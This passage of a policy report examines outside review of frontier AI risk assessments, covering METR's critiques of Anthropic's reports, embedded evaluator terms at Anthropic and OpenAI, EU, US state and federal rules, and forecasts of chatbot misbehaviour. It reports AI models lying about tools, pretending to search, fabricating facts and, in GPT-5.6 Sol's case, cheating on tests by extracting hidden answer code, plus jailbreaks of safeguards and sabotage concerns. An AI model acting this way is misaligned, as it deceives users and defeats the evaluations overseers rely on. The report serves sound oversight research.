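Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered automated research. A model that could do a researcher's job might speed up AI development or weapons research to a dangerous degree. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. It argued that the model could not do the work of even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

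METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, explains that this depended on a survey because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

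| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic followed up with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In its March review, METR had accepted that all five changed their minds. The error came out only in correspondence during the next outside review.

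The answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest was "below 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at 1 in 1,000 would have ticked the same box. Nobody could sensibly apply an adjustment factor to such a result, because multiplying "below 50%" by ten, for example, gives "below 500%", which doesn't rule out any probability. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

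The procedure also favoured reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their responses would help decide whether the model needed to move to a higher safety level, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Employees got a chance to reconsider a careless "likely" but not a careless "unlikely". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but a procedure like this still makes optimism bias more likely. METR also doubted that employees could judge the question well, because it had found in earlier research that people answering similar surveys were poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

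The argument also had a flaw that a larger and fairer survey would not have fixed. A model might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. Such a model would not fully replace researchers, but it could make AI progress much faster and bring the same dangers. Anthropic had also assumed, without explicit argument, that automation would show up in AI research before it reached fields such as biology, and METR wanted evidence for this.

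METR found the evidence inadequate and wrote that, on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because there was no credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and dropped that objection from an updated version of the review, but kept its objections to the survey's design and the logic of the argument.

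### A verdict that depended on the release

A reviewer working before the release could not have used months of public experience with the model. METR began this review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April, when the model was already widely available. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and that if the answers had been unsatisfactory it would have classed some issues as critical, meaning serious enough to make it reject the conclusion. So if a rule had required METR's approval before release, the same document might well have delayed a model that METR later judged safe.

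Public use is better evidence about some risks than others. Many people had reason to get as much research work as possible out of Opus 4.6, so if it had been able to replace researchers, somebody would probably have noticed. Public use is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because successful sabotage may stay hidden and a rare catastrophe is unlikely to happen in a few weeks anyway. Yet in its March review, METR based some of its confidence about sabotage on weeks of use without a major incident.

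A regulator could obtain some of this evidence in advance by letting a small group use a model before everyone else. It could also require reviewers to state which of their conclusions they would have reached on the day of the decision. For automated research, even a review before public release may come too late, because the developer's own staff can start using the model for research as soon as it works.

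METR examined one later model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

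METR used a different timetable for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together over a fixed window of 16 February to 16 March. According to METR, the companies let it test internal models and read their raw reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public one, but had no editorial control. With a fixed window, everyone knows which evidence the reviewers had, and no company can choose a convenient moment for the review. But the review would not cover a stronger model that a company started using the day after the window closed.

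### Could a gap in resources set the factor?

In September 2026 a group of outside researchers reviewed another of Anthropic's findings, this time using only public evidence. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but objected that the finding depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, but had disclosed no outside assessment of this one.

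The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation in one automated test that compared the model with people. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so a small budget may partly explain a low score.

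The estimate is rough. Two hours at $150 an hour cost $300, or 6 times the price of the tokens, and three hours at $250 an hour cost $750, or 15 times. The reviewers' range may be lower because the model also had access to a specialised processor, but they did not show their calculation.

A tenfold gap in resources does not by itself justify a tenfold adjustment factor, because the ratio measures spending, while the factor has to correct an estimated chance of harm, and the two may not increase in proportion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model passes a test 20% of the time on a million tokens and gains five percentage points whenever its budget doubles. With ten times the budget, it would pass about 37% of the time, less than twice as often. Another model might fail every attempt on a million tokens and pass half of them on ten million, even though multiplying its original score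 by ten would still give zero.

For a weapons risk, the regulator should care about how far the attackers' budget exceeds the test's, so the human participants are also the wrong comparison. A well-funded team could spend far more than a few hundred dollars on running a model, possibly a thousand times the test's budget or more.

The reviewers had a better suggestion, asking Anthropic to give the model more computing power, show how its score changed, or justify the existing limit. A regulator could use the resource ratio to decide when to require a retest, and apply a penalty factor until the developer had done it. Bank regulators similarly multiplied part of a bank's risk estimate by four until its model could capture sudden events such as defaults. The size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could remove it by retesting.

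### More access, and more redaction

When METR reviewed the two reports on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but never used it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but kept a right to redact sensitive information.

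Anthropic used its right to redact heavily in the first assessment METR published under high access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, the five passages missing from the February sabotage report had hardly mattered. With deeper access, METR got better evidence, but much of it was information that Anthropic did not want its competitors to see.

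Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in late November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had treated publishing the assessment and sharing it confidentially as one decision. Keeping trade secrets from competitors is a reason not to publish them, but a regulator could still read them in private.

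METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

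If a rule had set a limit of two, an adjustment factor of only 1.02 would have pushed the estimate of 1.97 over it. Even a small adjustment can therefore be useful when an estimate is close to a limit. But readers of the public report couldn't tell how close this estimate was, and they learned the figure only because a reviewer had seen the private version.

### The terms at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

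| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like for METR, less for other evaluators | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
| Delay | METR's review of the mid-July models appeared on 5 November | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
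| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Right to publish | No veto over METR's reports | Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The restriction on internal models would be a serious problem for staged review, because any model that reviewers examine before release is still internal. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will have six weeks with a few models, at least one of them internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, even if the public does not. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

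Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against rumour and also lets OpenAI block an employee's warning if Apollo cannot verify it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

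Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that Apollo could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance, and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that such assessments had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

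By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about the scope of Apollo's review. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the review to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that outside researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Whoever is right, the two companies should have agreed on the scope in writing before the work began. A rule would need to name someone other than the developer to resolve such disputes.

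### Who pays, and who can say no

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. In September 2026, however, Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but no such system exists. A regulator could create one by charging developers a fee and choosing the reviewers itself, much as Norway's finance ministry keeps a list of approved consultants.

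Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The concern about these ties deserves some weight, but METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May it publicly called the company's evidence inadequate, and it pressed for a correction to a misleading count.

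Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can raise a bank's multiplier or forbid it to use its model. METR could not have stopped Anthropic from selling Opus 4.6, however weak it found the evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

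## What AI law and current proposals require

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports under terms that Anthropic had agreed to and could withdraw. A law could make those terms binding and require developers to add a margin to their own risk estimates. By late 2026, the European Union had rules on both outside review and margins, and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI. None of these rules or laws specifies a numerical margin or lets an outside reviewer block a release.

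### A European margin with no number

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These developers must test each model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice with the practical detail in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

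A developer that signs the Code must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, or that someone gets around the safeguards. The Code's list of reasons an assessment might be wrong includes weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", a phrase that comes close to describing reference class forecasting.

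But the Code gives no figure for the margin and no method for calculating one. It also lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate", to which a numerical factor cannot be applied. For the main dangers, including weapons and loss of control, developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, so the margin will often be a gap between a test score and a tier. In a hypothetical case where a model reaches a dangerous tier when it passes 60% of the tasks in a test, one developer might add safeguards at 40% and another at 58%. Both would have a margin, and the Code would require each developer only to justify the one it chose.

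The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, can at least find out what margins they use, because each developer must send it a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and gives details of the margin. Developers can redact the report only on national security grounds. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The Code doesn't require anyone to compare these estimates with what happened, but the AI Office could do so after a few years and would then have a record of forecast errors like the one behind Britain's transport uplifts.

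### Stages without a gatekeeper

The Code calls for assessment throughout a model's life. During development, the developer runs light tests at trigger points it defines itself, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. It carries out a full assessment at least before release, and another if something undermines its case, such as a serious incident or new tools for the model. It must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. It may continue with development, release or use only if it has found the risk acceptable.

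These points resemble the gates in a British gateway review, except that the developer itself decides whether to pass through each one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

As part of the full assessment, independent external evaluators must test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators should have adequate access and enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. However, the Code does not require them to check the argument that the developer builds on the test results, which is where Barrett's team found some of the most serious gaps in DeepMind's safety case. The Code also lists three qualifications for evaluators (expertise, information security and a promise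 of confidentiality), none of which concerns who pays them.

A developer that can't find an evaluator has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is the closest any current rule comes to linking adjustment factors with independent review, because less outside review should mean a larger margin. But the rule doesn't say how much larger, so the increase could be negligible, and a developer that dislikes outside scrutiny might not search very hard for an evaluator.

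### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a developer just for refusing to supply information. A further regulation, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August and covers how the Commission chooses independent experts and how developers must give access to their models.

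These powers are much stronger than METR's, but the Commission will often use them late. A developer can deliver its report as late as the day it releases the model, or up to 15 business days afterwards if it sends a shorter version first, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission may therefore be judging a model that millions of people already use, and withdrawing it would be harder than delaying its release would have been.

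The AI Office is also short of staff. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two are similar because New York's governor had the RAISE bill amended to bring it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

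The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, although it doesn't have to involve any. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers, housed in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

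Nine of the twelve company safety frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks makes those conditions binding, which gives a cautious company a reason to write them vaguely or leave them out.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers won't need an audit until 2028.

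The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions, and under that version of the bill, state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee an unredacted assessment in December 2026, and a regulator in Illinois could likewise be unable to get an unredacted report.

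The Illinois act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. But it sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, so a developer can treat any probability as acceptable. An adjustment factor would have no effect without such a limit.

The penalties are also much smaller than Europe's. Latham & Watkins (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million.

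### Testing in Washington

In 2026, the US federal government did not require developers to have their AI models reviewed before release. Developers could offer a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and could stop doing so at any time. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little for systematic testing.

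On 12 June 2026 the government nevertheless issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing what had made the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, according to Sexton, but the government treated it very differently.

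*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes such interventions as regular and their criteria as unspecified, but doesn't list the interventions. Even if Fable 5 was the only case, the arrangement was flawed because the people who tested models had no power to stop them, and those who did have that power did not have to consult the testers or publish their reasons.

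Congress had several proposals to consider, including a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

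A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for bigger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

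The auditors in the FRONTIER Act are private companies called Independent Verification Organizations. Under Sexton's reading of the bill, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model, even during development. But nobody has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough. Because the reporting requirement applies only when an auditor finds an imminent danger, a safety case with a flawed step might never trigger it, since a gap in the reasoning isn't evidence of a specific threat.

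### Two proposals from August 2026

Sexton proposes a compulsory review of every frontier model before release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Reviewers would also work with the developer during training and after release, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could conduct the reviews. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible.

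He says he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, and he thinks it already has one. That is a little misleading, because a rule that keeps failed models off the market is a veto. His proposal would make the government's veto more predictable, but it includes no margin and doesn't define "safe to release", so reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a federal regulator set minimum requirements for every developer's safety framework and raise them over time. The group promises that the public would never face "lower safety margins" than in the previous cycle, but it does not specify a number for those margins. Its plan also covers models that a company uses only internally.

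Examiners under the plan would ask separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, two questions that an Illinois audit would not separate. Private auditors might eventually help with the first question, but the government would always answer the second. At first, the government would do all the examinations itself. Later, if enough accredited auditors existed, each developer would also hire one for each type of risk. In a final phase, two private auditors would examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government.

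Having two teams examine the same safety framework separately costs more, but their disagreements show how reliable the reviews are, an advantage the group mentions only briefly. A regulator could use a record of those disagreements when deciding how much margin to require.

The framework would have to include conditions for stopping, and work would halt while a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate. The government could also issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This protects developers from an unexplained directive like the one against Fable 5, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer.

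### Britain's tests without a statute

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In April 2026, developers still had no obligation to act on AISI's findings, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

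The same article reports that AISI's experts spent six hours on GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them for a wide range of requests. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for serious cyberattacks. AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model. The fix may well have worked, but a rule could have required OpenAI to let AISI repeat its test on the public version before release, which might have delayed the release by only days.

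### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can prove. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, rather than one product at a time.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some private information about it | Yes, pilots have taken place |
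| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internal workings, unredacted safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internal access to all models, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, with checks for active deception | Not yet |

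Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They accept that these audits can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. In the terms used for infrastructure, such audits could reduce optimism bias but would often miss strategic misrepresentation. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception, but nobody can yet deliver them. For now, this weakens the argument for relying on audits to stop a developer from lowering its base estimate to offset an adjustment factor.

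The proposal also covers how an accurate audit can mislead. A company might have a safe public model and a riskier internal one, or it might loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Findings should therefore list the conditions they depend on and expire automatically when those conditions change. Edinburgh's tram company kept its reduced allowance after the reasons for it had gone. An expiry rule would have cancelled the reduction.

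Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of assessment and could gain from more demand for it. Still, the proposal openly acknowledges what its lower levels can't do. It calls for accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and a body to inspect the auditors, but would give the auditors no power to stop a model.

### Objections to compulsory review

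Some opponents of detailed rules would stop at disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to keep many of the important details secret, and that outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. The reviews of Anthropic support this argument, because METR found one important mistake only by asking questions in private.

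Delay is a stronger objection. Developers release models every few months, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can take years to review a product, as Sexton acknowledges. A level 2 audit might finish after the developer had replaced the model. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and shorter reviews after a release or a serious incident. Reviewers could also start during training, leaving little to do at the end. However, a hurried review can verify less, and METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust even in a ten-week review.

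The public cost looks modest compared with what developers spend. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its present budget. The rules from Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training models, so a CAISI budget of that size would be no more than the smallest of these companies spends on training. The cost to developers, in staff time and postponed sales, could be far larger, and neither paper estimates it.

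Reviewers might also leak trade secrets or a model. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on the premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers, and that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers without a reviewer's involvement. Each extra person with access adds some risk, but on-site work and restricted notes can keep it small if the review team is also small.

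The shortage of reviewers is harder to address. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no healthy market of private auditors today and admits that one may never appear. Its plan therefore starts with government examiners, and it suggests hiring and paying them under the special rules of a national laboratory. But those examiners would have to come from the same small group of experts that developers want to employ. Britain's project reviews ran into a similar shortage in 2011. A regulator could limit the problem by reviewing only the few most capable models at first.

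Whoever controls the reviews might abuse them. A government could block a company it dislikes, and Sexton suspects that Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War influenced the Fable 5 directive. He offers no proof, but the lack of published reasons makes the suspicion hard to dismiss. If private auditors make the decision instead, those who depend on developers for income may approve whatever developers submit.

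Americans for Responsible Innovation would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, and rotate the examiners. These safeguards work better against industry capture than against political interference, for which published criteria and a quick appeal to a court are more useful. A numerical limit would also help, because officials would find it harder to treat two models with the same adjusted estimate differently.

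### How the rules and proposals compare

| Rule or proposal | Margin | Number | Stages | Reviewer independence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required | None | Light tests during development, full assessment before release | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; no test of who pays | Developer must stop if risk is unacceptable; Commission can restrict the model |
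| California and New York | None | None | Published summary at release | No outside review required | Only through the developer's own framework |
| Illinois | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | No shared financial interests; developer pays | Only through the developer's own framework |
| CAISI, 2026 | None | None | Voluntary tests before release | Government testers | None for CAISI; the government has used export controls |
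| AISI, 2026 | None | None | Voluntary tests before release | Government testers | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None reported | None reported | Audits and continuing assessments | Licensed auditors, paid by developers | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Third Way | None | None | During training, before release and afterwards | CAISI or licensed auditors | A model that fails cannot go on sale |
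| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Cannot fall between cycles | None | Critical points in development and use | Government first; private auditors later, paid through a fund | Stop conditions in the framework; emergency order with court review |
| Brundage and colleagues | None | None | Periodic audits, plus reviews after major changes | Disclosure of financial ties; waiting periods between jobs | None |

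## How well AI risk estimates can be checked against outcomes

A regulator could set a numerical margin using the method behind Britain's road uplifts, which requires past estimates paired with actual outcomes. AI developers have begun to collect such pairs for common kinds of misbehaviour, such as a chatbot lying about the tools it used, but almost none exist for the rare, severe harms that safety cases mainly address.

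### Forecasting how often a chatbot will misbehave

OpenAI has the best record so far. Before releasing a model, the company takes users' conversations with the previous model, deletes the last reply in each and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for how often the new model will misbehave after release. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

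The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a behaviour that turned up in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. The most careful test was on GPT-5.4, with outcomes from about 700,000 conversations. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 | Observed ÷ forecast |
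|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and one was right. A split that uneven could easily be due to chance. The sizes of the errors are more worrying, because the largest overestimate was about 1.5 times the observed rate and nine of the underestimates were off by a larger factor.

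Twenty pairs of forecast and observed rates are just enough to try reference class forecasting. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the observed rate was no more than about 2.2 times the forecast, so the P80 adjustment factor would be about 2.2. The P50 factor would be about 1.2. But all 20 pairs come from one release of one model, and the worst forecast would still have been about nine times too low after the P80 adjustment.

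The factor might also be out of date. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the live product, and estimated that a perfect copy would have cut the worst error from 21 times to about 2.5 times. They have since fixed the suspected cause. A regulator that applied last year's factor to this year's better forecasts would be correcting for a fault that no longer exists.

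OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers filed only the first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, which stopped them from fitting the forecasts to those outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

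A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. It was closer on 9 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was slightly better. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed, which are the ones a regulator cares most about. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

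The same grader defines both the forecast and the outcome, so both omit any misbehaviour it can't detect. Banks had a similar problem when they tested their risk models against profits that included fees. The main study also excluded business customers and the coding agent Codex, where a model can do more damage than in a chat. In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated coding work by OpenAI staff, and a judging model could hardly distinguish the simulations from real work. They published forecasts of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in that coding work, but no outcomes to compare them with.

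An independent reviewer could make a rougher forecast without OpenAI's private data. When the researchers used public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private ones. Under a staged review, the reviewer could therefore make a forecast before release and score it a few weeks later.

### A test result between 11 and 270 hours

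Even the outcome can be hard to pin down. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. According to METR, the result depends on what one does with the cheating:

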